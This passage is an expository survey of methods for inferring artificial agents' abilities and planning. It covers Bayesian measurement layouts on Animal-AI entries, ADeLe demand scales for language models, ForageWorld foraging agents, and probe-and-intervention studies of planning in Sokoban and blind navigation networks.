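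A small change to a task can leave researchers unable to compute how an ideal learner would behave. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) uses a simplified version of Alchemy in which the learner tries any potion on any stone and sees the result. The researchers could compute the best way to experiment when the potions always worked the same way, but not when one kind of stone changed at random.

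These limits restrict researchers to rather artificial tasks. The meta-reviewer of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted it, doubts that problems with exact solutions resemble those that matter in practice. Mikulik and colleagues accept that networks may not reach the ideal in more complex tasks. They note that their method of translating internal states does not need an ideal learner, so researchers could use it to compare two trained networks instead. Such a comparison could show that the networks work alike, but not that either is right.

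Even when researchers can compute an ideal, it depends on their assumptions about the agent's experience and goals. A network trained on linked levers looks like a poor learner compared with an ideal observer for independent levers, although it may be close to ideal for linked ones. The ideal also depends on the discount factor. At 0.1, pulling the informative lever once and then the target four times is worth only about 1.1, less than the 1.4 expected from a single guess. An agent trained with that discount factor would be right to guess, even if it understood exactly what it could learn from the informative lever.

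## Inferring an agent's abilities from many tasks at once

Suppose an agent in the Animal-AI arena watches food roll behind a wall and then fails to fetch it. It may not know that the food still exists, or it may have poor sight, steer badly, or forget where the food went. Control tasks can test these explanations one at a time. With enough varied tasks, researchers can estimate all the abilities together, because each weakness produces a different pattern of failures. An agent with poor sight should do worse with small food even when nothing hides it, while a forgetful agent should do worse the longer the food stays out of sight.

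Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a statistical method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. The method requires a description of each task and a record of which tasks the agent passed. Unlike a comparison with an ideal learner, it does not require working out the best possible strategy.

### How a measurement layout works

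Burden and colleagues call their model of a test a measurement layout. It is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which ones affect which. The researchers know the features of each test item in advance, such as how far away the food is. They have to infer the agent's cognitive profile, which has three parts:

- **Abilities**, such as navigation or memory, which help the agent meet an item's demands.
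- **Biases**, such as a tendency to turn right, which help on some items and hurt on others.
- **Noise**, which covers successes and failures that the item's features do not explain.

The chance of meeting a single demand depends on how far the ability exceeds it:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\text{ability} - \text{demand}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the ability equals the demand, 88% when the ability is 2 units higher and 12% when it is 2 units lower. The ability therefore has the same unit as the demand. An agent with a memory ability of 4 seconds has a 50% chance of remembering food that has been out of sight for 4 seconds.

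When a task requires several abilities, the layout multiplies the chances that each ability will be sufficient. An agent that sees the food 90% of the time but can reach it only 10% of the time will succeed on about 9% of attempts, despite its good sight. If one ability can make up for another, researchers can add their contributions instead.

### From results to a profile and back

Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent's navigation ability is either good (6 metres) or poor (2 metres), and its memory is either good (6 seconds) or poor (2 seconds). The four combinations are equally likely at first. The agent watches food disappear 4 metres away and must wait 4 seconds before it can move. It passes with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78 if both abilities are good, 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.10 if only one is, and 0.01 if neither is.

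The agent fails. It then faces food that is 4 metres away but stays in view, so that memory does not matter, and this time it succeeds. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities:

| Navigation | Memory | At the start | After the failure | After the success too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 25% | 7% | 16% |
| Good | Poor | 25% | 30% | 65% |
| Poor | Good | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| Poor | Poor | 25% | 33% | 10% |

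After the failure, poor navigation and poor memory each have a probability of 63%. The success lowers the probability of poor navigation to 19%. It also raises the probability of poor memory to 75%, even though the second item did not test memory, because poor navigation is now a less likely explanation for the earlier failure. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation.

The same equations predict how the agent will do on new items. If food is 2 metres away and in view, the agent should get it 89% of the time. If the food has been out of sight for 6 seconds, the agent should get it 11% of the time. Someone who knew only that the agent had passed half its tests would predict 50% in both cases.

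In a real layout, abilities can take any value within a range. A computer draws many ability profiles, choosing each in proportion to how well it explains the results. The average of these profiles is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### Methods that need a population

Psychologists have long inferred abilities from test results, usually by comparing many people. They use factor analysis to look for a few hidden factors that explain why some scores rise and fall together across many subjects and tests. If people who are good at mental rotation also tend to be good at finding their way, one factor may lie behind both. These correlations come from differences between subjects, so a single subject's scores don't provide them.

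Item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams, is closer to a measurement layout. In its simplest form, the chance that subject *j* passes item *i* is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$$

where θ is the subject's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. But researchers estimate the difficulty from how well the subjects did, so it can change when new subjects join. This matters little for human populations, which change slowly, but new AI systems appear all the time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that two factor analyses of language models, only months apart, found different factors.

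In a measurement layout, an item's demands depend on its own features, such as food being 4 metres away, and not on who takes the test. Researchers can therefore profile one agent without testing any others. Animal researchers often reason this way because they have few subjects. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which abilities matter and how they combine, so a layout, unlike factor analysis, cannot reveal a factor that nobody expected.

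### Sixty-eight competitors

Burden and colleagues first profiled 68 entries in the Animal-AI competition, without knowing how any of them worked. They used 69 fairly simple tasks and a layout with two abilities, navigation (*N*) and vision (*V*):

$$P_{\text{nav}} = \sigma\!\left(N - d\left(1 + \tfrac{h}{2}\right) + \beta x\right), \qquad P_{\text{vis}} = \sigma(V - s)$$

Here *d* is the distance to the food, and *h* is 0 if the food is in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is to the side and 1 if it is behind. The bias β helps or hurts depending on *x*, which is −1 for food on the left and 1 for food on the right. The demand on vision, *s*, is higher for smaller food. The layout multiplies the two results and then allows for noise:

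$$P(\text{success}) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,P_{\text{nav}}\,P_{\text{vis}} + \varepsilon\,\nu$$

The noise level ε lies between 0 and 1, and ν is a constant, one minus the agent's average score.

The table compares two competitors. The last row shows the estimates before any results come in, when every value in the range is equally likely. The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) | Noise (0 to 1) |
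|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |
| sparklemotion | 36% | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.59 ± 0.45 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| Before testing | | 2.65 ± 1.53 | 0.95 ± 0.55 | 0.50 ± 0.29 |

Juohmaru behaved much as the layout assumes an agent will, doing worse when the food was smaller, further away or behind the agent. Sparklemotion's failures were not closely related to these features, and its estimates for both abilities were low.

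Juohmaru's estimates for navigation and vision are almost the same as before testing and only somewhat more certain, so its middling profile may reflect a lack of evidence as much as middling ability. The evidence that sparklemotion navigated badly is stronger, because its navigation estimate moved a long way and became much more certain. The two agents' noise levels are too close to show that one was more erratic than the other. The evidence of bias was also weak. The strongest rightward bias that Burden and colleagues mention, in an agent called Thursday, was 1.14 ± 0.76, compared with 0 ± 1 before testing.

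Burden and colleagues tested the layout by fitting it to four fifths of the tasks and predicting the agent's results on the rest, and they repeated this 15 times. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a pass and the result, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the layout's predictions were better than those based on the agent's average score.

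It did not beat the average for the best and worst agents, whose results varied little. The formula also underestimates near-perfect agents, giving them at most an 87% chance of success even with both abilities at their maximum and the easiest possible food. The competition's winner passed 99% of these tasks, so predicting 99% every time works better.

### Thirty agents with known abilities

Burden and colleagues could not check the profiles directly because nobody knew the competitors' true abilities, so they split into two teams for a second study. Team A invented 30 agents, and Team B tried to work out each agent's profile from its results without knowing how Team A had designed it. Both teams knew the tests, which came from the object permanence battery that Voudouris and colleagues had built.

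Each invented agent was a set of rules that gave its chance of passing each task, and never moved around an arena. One agent, for example, had object permanence and passed 95% of tasks without lava, but only 10% of tasks with lava.

Team B's layout included seven abilities: object permanence, memory, vision, moving on flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and lava. The demand on object permanence rose with how long the food was out of sight and how many places it could be in. The layout also multiplied the result by the chance of remembering, since an agent that forgets the food cannot use the knowledge that it still exists.

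Three of the agents each passed about 60% of the tasks but had different weaknesses. One failed on ramps, one could not see small food, and one favoured the left. Team B identified all three weaknesses and described about 75% of the 30 agents correctly overall. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence but had a specific weakness elsewhere.

Burden and colleagues also compared the estimated abilities with the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The root-mean-square error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. Including the relevant features did not improve every estimate, though. The error for vision was higher for these 13 agents (0.24) than for all 30 (0.16).

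For 21 agents, the layout predicted performance on new tasks from the same battery better than the agent's average score did. It predicted equally well for four agents and worse for five. For three of the four, the average was already almost as good a prediction as possible, such as for an agent that had a 0.5 probability of passing each task.

### Explanations missing from the layout

Team A also included two "fraudsters", agents that lacked object permanence and went to where they had last seen the food. Team B concluded that both had object permanence. The fraudsters' shortcut fails only on some of the chick tasks, which made up 36 of the 586 tests with hidden food. The fraudsters passed 99% and 94% of all the tasks, and the layout could fit their few failures as noise or minor weaknesses.

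Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight in such cases. One could also add a feature that records whether the food is still where the agent last saw it. Either change could expose the fraudsters, but only if the researchers already suspect that agents might use this shortcut.

Agent 23 could find hidden food in the cup tasks but hardly ever in the others. The layout had no feature for the type of task. Of the tests with hidden food, only the cup tasks had no platforms, so Team B reasonably but wrongly inferred that the agent had trouble with platforms as well as weak object permanence.

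Even so, the layout's predictions for agent 23 improved more on the average score than its predictions for any other agent, with a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.250. "Fails on platforms" and "fails outside the cup tasks" predict the same results for hidden food if platforms appear in every task except the cup tasks. A cup task with a platform would distinguish the two explanations. Accurate predictions on the same battery are therefore weak evidence that a profile has the right explanation.

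As with fitted models of learning, a wrong explanation can fit best when the true one is not among the candidates. Burden and colleagues recommend looking for a missing ability or bias when the estimates remain very uncertain. This advice would not have helped much here, because the estimates of the fraudsters' object permanence were high and fairly certain, and all three agents had very low noise.

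### Profiles of cooperation

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later applied Burden and colleagues' method to settings with several agents, using entries in the Melting Pot contest. In that contest, groups of agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in simulated worlds. Some entries had learned their policies, and others followed hand-written rules. The contest's organisers had marked which of 16 demands, such as returning favours or following conventions, were present in each of 51 test scenarios.

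The layout estimated how likely each entry was to cope with a demand when it was present, and how well it did when demands were absent. High-scoring entries tended to do better when cooperation was not needed, while some lower-scoring ones were better at following conventions and returning favours. The winning entry used a hand-written policy tailored to particular worlds. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading entries may have gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought little benefit.

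The individual abilities are harder to interpret. Time pressure, choosing partners and the risk of being shut out of the group always occurred in the same scenarios, so no analysis of these results could separate their effects. Tešić and colleagues kept only time pressure, so a low estimate for it could reflect a problem with any of the three. They also dropped demands that were not associated with lower scores among the better entries, so their choice of features depended on a population of agents, even though they then fitted each entry separately. For most entries, the predictions were more accurate than using the average score, but they were poor for several, which the researchers left out when they compared profiles.

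### General scales for demands

Metres and seconds suit an arena, but many tasks have no such obvious units. Zhou and colleagues tried to solve this for language models with ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that uses 18 general scales. The scales cover areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and other sources of difficulty such as how unusual a question is. Each scale has a written guide that describes its levels, from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

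A model's ability on a scale is defined as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success when no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If testers added many more of the hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict, from the demand ratings, whether that language model would answer a given question correctly. They assessed the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the language model got right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.84 for familiar kinds of task, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. A language model they trained to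 make the same predictions from the text of the questions scored 0.84 on familiar tasks but 0.79 on new ones.

These results show that the demand ratings contain useful information, much of which carries over to new tasks. They do not directly test the ability profiles, because the statistical models learned from the ratings and did not use the profiles.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's summary for a wider audience, *ADeLe*, reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, but these are for familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct. The AUROCs for new tasks were 0.85 and 0.84.

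ADeLe also loses some of the triangulation in measurement layouts, because it estimates each ability largely on its own. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a question at level 4 for formal science and level 3 for natural science. A model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science would probably fail it because its natural science is too weak. ADeLe would count the failure against the model's formal science and ignore it when estimating its natural science. According to the same analysis, the questions stop at level 5, which makes estimates for the strongest models less reliable, and all of them are text-only.

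### Comparing profiles between agents

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) combined general demand scales with a measurement layout, which estimates abilities jointly. Two language models rated how much each of about 19,500 questions demanded of 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed, then merged the rest into eight groups because many demands rose and fell together.

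They tested the method on 20 simulated agents with known ability profiles. Its estimates of the agents' relative strengths and weaknesses had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. But when each agent had its own intercept, a constant in the formula that raises or lowers its chance of success on every question, the correlation for overall ability was only 0.12.

If every ability goes up by 1 and the intercept goes down by 1, all the predictions stay the same, so the results cannot determine which values are right. When Prunty and colleagues fitted all the agents together with one shared intercept, the correlation rose to 0.98. One agent's results may therefore be enough to find its strengths and weaknesses, but comparing its overall level with another agent's requires a common reference point. Burden and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the intercept, which fixes the reference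 point by assumption.

This test was easier than the one Team B faced, because Prunty and colleagues used the same formula to simulate the agents and to recover their profiles. It shows that the calculation works if the formula is right. The test could not have revealed a fraudster, since no simulated agent used a strategy outside the formula.

Prunty and colleagues then profiled six language models from Google and OpenAI, none of which is now among the companies' best. All six had similar strengths and weaknesses. General knowledge was usually their highest ability, and object permanence was the lowest on average. The models were answering benchmark questions, so the results do not show whether an agent would look for food behind a wall. The estimates for object permanence were also strongly correlated with those for another ability (0.73 on average), so the questions did not separate the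 two well.

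## Analysing free behaviour together with network activity

A measurement layout can find only the abilities its designers thought to include, and most of the other methods also begin with a task built to answer one question. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, often let the animal do as it likes instead, record as much as they can, and look for patterns afterwards. Neuroscientists also record brain activity, so that they can relate the animal's behaviour to the brain activity just before it.

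Foraging suits this approach because the animal has to explore, remember places and weigh food against danger. But Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForageWorld* that most research on navigation uses small arenas with few obstacles, partly because brain activity is hard to record in natural settings. With a simulated agent, researchers can log every action and the activity of every unit in the network.

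An earlier study, *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), used a fairly simple 3D world with a known best strategy. The agents learned to weigh the food left in a patch against the time needed to reach another, and came close to the best strategy once the researchers allowed for discounting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues built a much richer world, ForageWorld, and had to work out the agents' strategy from their behaviour and network activity.

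### The world and the agent

ForageWorld is a grid of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, about 1% of the grid. It eats cows, which wander out from fixed places and are replaced slowly after being eaten. Lakes never run dry. Predators chase the agent when they see it, and the agent can't move while it sleeps. Each episode takes place in a new arena and lasts until the agent dies or reaches 100,000 steps.

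The reward at each step depends on four internal levels:

$$R = 0.1\,\big(1 + \operatorname{sign}(\text{health}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{food}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{drink}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{energy}-5)\big)$$

The sign function gives 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. An agent therefore gets 0.5 per step when all four levels are above 5, 0.3 when one is low, and 0.1 when two are low. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only when all four levels are high, but their formula also gives a positive reward when one or two are low. The formula has no bonus for exploring, remembering or planning.

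The main agents had a recurrent network with 512 memory units. The researchers trained them for three billion steps by PPO, the model-free method that Voudouris and colleagues also used, and removed 90% of the recurrent network's weights partway through. They also made the network estimate its own position relative to where it started, and penalised its errors:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + 0.025\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2$$

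Here *p* is the true position and *p̂* is the network's estimate. This extra objective greatly affects what the results mean.

### From exploring to revisiting

The researchers first plotted the agents' paths. In a new arena, an agent made gradually wider loops out from its starting point and back, each in a new direction. After that it mostly moved directly between food patches it had already found, though it still explored some. Ants and bees make similar loops in unfamiliar places, and mice in a new maze also explore widely before heading straight for places they know.

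A clustering program then sorted the movements into three types by step length and turning angle. Short-range movement was common near food, while mid-range movement often occurred when predators were around.

Even a program that wandered at random would shift somewhat from exploring to revisiting, because at the start there is nowhere to go back to. The direct routes are better evidence of memory, since the agent can't see a patch until it is within about five squares. Agents without a recurrent network also got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. The likeness to insects is weaker evidence, because the researchers judged it by eye.

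### Which patch the agent returns to

To find out how agents chose between known patches, Simmons-Edler and colleagues used logistic regression, the method that Akam and colleagues applied to the two-step task. They treated the point 50 steps before each meal as the moment of choice, and used the agent's history with each patch to predict whether the agent chose it. The data covered 7,978 decisions by five agents.

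| History of the patch | Coefficient | Agents preferred patches |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 | visited more recently |
| Cows seen there | +0.531 | with more cows |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its position there | +0.095 | where the error was larger |
| Encounters with predators | −0.093 | with fewer encounters |
| Rate of eating there | −0.080 | where they had eaten less |
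| Time spent there | −0.064 | where they had stayed less long |
| Rate of drinking there | +0.007 | (no reliable effect) |

A coefficient of 0.531 means that one more unit on the cow scale multiplies the odds of choosing the patch by e^0.531, or 1.7. The paper calls the first variable "recency", but its negative coefficient fits the stated preference for recent visits only if the variable measures the time since the last visit. One caption also describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, which contradicts the coefficient.

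The two largest effects are far too strong to be due to chance, but the regression explains little of the behaviour. Its log-likelihood of −5,019 means that it typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two largest effects are also hard to interpret. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest in a 2026 article that agents prefer recently visited patches because they remember them more clearly. But a patch the agent left recently is probably close by, and the regression has no term for distance, so an agent that went to the nearest patch could show the same effect. The effect of the number of cows is hard to interpret because the researchers counted a choice only if it ended in a meal, and agents can eat only where there are cows. They also report that the preference for patches with larger position errors appeared only in some runs.

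Mini and colleagues show how a regression can separate explanations like these. They measured both the straight-line distance to the cheese and the number of steps their cheese-seeking network needed to reach it. The straight-line distance helped predict the network's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. This suggests that the network is more likely to go to the cheese when it is close on the screen, even if the walls make the route long.

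### A sudden change during training

Early in training, ForageWorld agents stayed near their starting point and waited for food to come to them. Around 20,000 training iterations, or 1.3 billion steps, they abruptly began to travel much further, balance food and water better, and make far more tools. After that, they gradually got better at dealing with predators. The reward curve only partly showed these changes.

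The researchers describe this as the emergence of higher-level strategies. However, their baseline settings also put the removal of the weights at step 20,000, in the middle of training. If both figures count the same iterations, removing the weights may have contributed to the change. Comparing these agents with ones that kept all their weights would settle this. The researchers did find that the two kinds of agent performed about equally well by the end.

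### Reading positions from the network's memory

The researchers then trained decoders to read the agent's position from its hidden state. Each decoder was a linear formula that turned the 512 numbers of the hidden state *h* into two coordinates:

$$f(h_t) = A h_t + b$$

They trained a separate decoder for each interval, such as 20 steps ago or 50 steps ahead, on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter. For intervals of up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, the decoders did better than a baseline derived from the agent's average displacement. The same decoder worked in many arenas. The decoders could recover position relative to the starting point but not relative to the agent's own body.

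In their 2026 article, Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the prediction of future positions "a strong indicator of planning". There are two problems with this.

The first is that an agent's current position helps a lot in predicting its later position, whether or not the agent plans. Suppose the agent's east-west position varies around the centre of the arena with a standard deviation of 20 squares, and positions 100 steps apart have a correlation of 0.5. If we guess the agent will stay where it is, our typical error is 20 squares. If we guess it will be half as far from the centre as it is now, our typical error falls to about 17. This beats the baseline using only the knowledge that agents tend to come back towards the middle. Knowing the agent's direction of travel would reduce the error further.

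Regular movement would also let a decoder recover past positions from the hidden state about as far back as it can predict future ones, which is what the researchers found. A fairer comparison would give a second decoder the agent's current view and its recent positions and actions. Only the improvement in prediction from adding the hidden state to those inputs could be evidence of a plan.

The second problem is that the decoders could read position because an extra training objective had explicitly rewarded the network for making it readable. When the researchers removed this objective, the decoders did no better than the baseline. In the largest arenas, agents trained without the objective survived less well, so keeping track of position seems to have been useful. But their movement patterns changed little. Either the looping and revisiting do not depend on the position information that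 the decoders found, or these agents stored position in a form that a linear decoder could not read.

The evidence still indicates that the agents used memory to survive, explored new arenas in an organised way, and returned to food they could no longer see. It also indicates that agents with the extra objective kept a record of where they were. An agent could do all of this without comparing possible futures before it moves. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans its route to food, decides each step from memory, or follows a simple rule.

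### Why information in a network may go unused

A decoder can find information in a network that the network does not use. Suppose the sign in the seven-square maze is red or blue at random, regardless of where the exit is. The hidden state might still contain a trace of the colour, just because the network received it together with the direction. A decoder could then read the colour perfectly, although changing the colour would never change the agent's turn.

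Network activity that helps predict an agent's future actions may not contain a plan. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four kinds of agent on the puzzle game Sokoban and tried to predict each agent's next five actions. For MuZero, which explicitly searches a learned model, access to the search raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. Access to the hidden activity of IMPALA, which researchers regard as a non-planning agent, also improved predictions somewhat. Chung and colleagues note that this activity might contain a plan, or might just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

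*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between what decoders could read from language models and what the models did. Three models had to reach a goal on a small grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, a linear decoder correctly identified the best move from the hidden activity while the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move and the decoder did not identify it. The researchers had trained the decoder on the right answers, so it may have computed part of the answer from information about the map in that activity. But it also did well where a simple rule based on distance to the goal failed.

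To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can change the relevant activity and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. They can replace that activity with activity from another situation, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese, or set it to zero. They can also add the decoder's weights to the activity, which changes the decoder's output. Any large enough disturbance may alter behaviour, so they need to compare the result with that of a random change of similar size. Luo and colleagues found that pushing activity in the decoder's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Pushing it in a direction learned from how activity differs between good and bad options worked more reliably.

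### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined decoding with interventions to test whether a Sokoban agent plans. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent was a DRC, a recurrent network trained by a model-free method. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer's memory is a grid with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Earlier researchers had found that DRC agents solve more puzzles if they have extra time before their first move. Planning could explain this, but a collection of learned rules of thumb might also benefit from more time.

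Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

**Finding the plan.** The researchers trained linear decoders, called probes, to predict these facts from the 32 numbers in the network's memory for a single square. As a control, they trained other probes on the board as the agent saw it. The memory probes did far better, so the memory contained more linearly readable information about these facts than the board did. When drawn as arrows, the predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

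The researchers then made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The predictions of its later moves improved steadily during the pause. Regular movement cannot explain the improvement, because the agent did not move and the board did not change. The ForageWorld study lacks this kind of evidence.

In some episodes, the arrows first showed a direct but blocked route to a target, then changed to a longer one that worked. Several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. These are selected examples, so the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms them.

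Finally, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's memory for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to its memory for the first square of the long route. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. The route was the agent's own path in 200 levels and a box's path in another 200.

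| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random probe | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because disturbing the agent's memory of the short route is sometimes enough to stop the agent from taking it. Their results also varied widely. The trained probes therefore had a modest advantage for boxes in the first layer, but a very large one in the third. After the interventions, the arrows usually showed the new route too, which suggests that the agent had changed its plan and was not just making isolated wrong moves.

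The researchers also tested the network at regular points in its training. The network began to benefit from extra time around when the probes began to work well. This fits their account, although many things improve together during training.

### From probes to the network's weights

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on their own DRC agent, using difficult levels. They scored the predictions by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real moves and raises few false alarms. They then used each probe to change the agent's memory and counted how often the agent's action changed as intended.

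| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1, out of 100) | Actions changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of boxes | 86 | 49% |
| Directions of the agent | 72 | 7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74 | 6% |

The last two probes predicted well but had almost no effect on behaviour. The agent resisted changes that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, which may explain some of the failures. When the researchers counted a test as a success if any safe alternative direction worked, the success rate for boxes rose to 83%, but the rate for the agent's own direction was still only 21%.

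This seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' success rates of 90% or more for the agent's route. The follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), suggests an explanation. The network's plan for the agent's movement affects its actions only when the agent is not pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' test levels, the agent was walking to the boxes, so its movement plan should have mattered, but in ordinary levels it spends much of its time pushing.

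The follow-up also used no probes. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory. Each channel holds one number per square, and 59 of them directly marked future routes. For example, one channel is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. When the researchers wiped these 59 channels at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Wiping the other 37 reduced it by 11%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41%, so the number of channels wiped does not fully explain the difference.

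Editing the channels also changed the agent's actions more reliably than editing through the probes. For the agent's own movement, the success rates were 53% and 21% respectively. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes partly relied on channels that merely correlated with the route. A probe can therefore identify the right information without reliably showing which parts of the network use it.

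The network's weights show how it builds a route. Some weights extend a route by one square in the direction of a push, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. If two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing channels, both routes stayed active.

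Although this network was trained without a model, it had learned part of one, because its weights encode where each push moves a box. The procedure for recovering a world model from an agent's choices can't show this, since it doesn't reveal what produces the choices. Whether the network evaluates its plans is less clear. The 2024 study found no sign that it assigns a value to each competing plan. According to the later study, the network tends to prefer short routes because they join up sooner, not because it has worked out their length. It rejects routes that hit a wall, which meets Bush and colleagues' second condition in a limited way.

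Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more networks of this design. But the design makes the mechanisms easier to find, because its memory has the same layout as the board, which shows researchers where to look. The 512 memory units of a ForageWorld agent have no such layout. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but left open whether agents in general learn to plan.

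AI systems can now do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents without internet access a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. On average, the group rediscovered 8.3 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from the work of Bush and colleagues. It was better at finding information that can be read from the network's activity than at designing interventions, and it missed that routes grow from both ends. The models' training data may have included the original paper, but other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings.

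### What blind agents remember

The Sokoban agent sees the whole board, while a ForageWorld agent must remember most of what it needs to know. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied a more extreme need for memory. Their agents had to reach a given point in unfamiliar simulated houses without sight, hearing or touch. They received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. Researchers can't remove an animal's senses so completely, so they can't rule out that it is using a landmark or a smell.

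The agents reached the goal 95% of the time, usually by following walls. To measure how much the agents relied on memory, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state at each step from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agents almost always failed. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. Unlike a decoder, this test shows that the agents used old information, because they did worse without it.

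Wijmans and colleagues then adapted a 1973 experiment in which Emil Menzel had a chimpanzee carried around a field and shown where food was hidden. When released, the animal took shortcuts between the hiding places instead of retracing the route. The researchers let one agent find its way to a goal, then gave its final memory to a second agent with the same start and goal. The second agent did much better than it would have without this memory, and skipped many of the first agent's detours. The researchers could also decode a rough floor plan from the memory, although they had not trained the agents to draw one.

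The position readings in ForageWorld depended on an objective that rewarded them, but here a map-like memory developed from the navigation reward alone. However, these agents received their position as an input, whereas a ForageWorld agent has to work it out. The transplant shows that the memory contains enough information for another agent to take shortcuts, but not that the first agent would have taken them.

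### What behaviour and activity each add

Researchers often learn what to look for inside a network by watching how the agent behaves. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the Sokoban agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward. Using probes, they found that the agent's plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times. They concluded that it was giving itself time to think before making a push it could not undo. Without the network activity, they could not have explained the circling, and a tester who saw only the agent's paths might have called it a mistake.

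Behavioural tests also cover the whole agent, including mechanisms that nobody has found. Someone who knew only about the cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues edited would have underestimated how well the network could find cheese. Internal analysis can distinguish agents that behave alike, and can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it or after the agent has dropped it.

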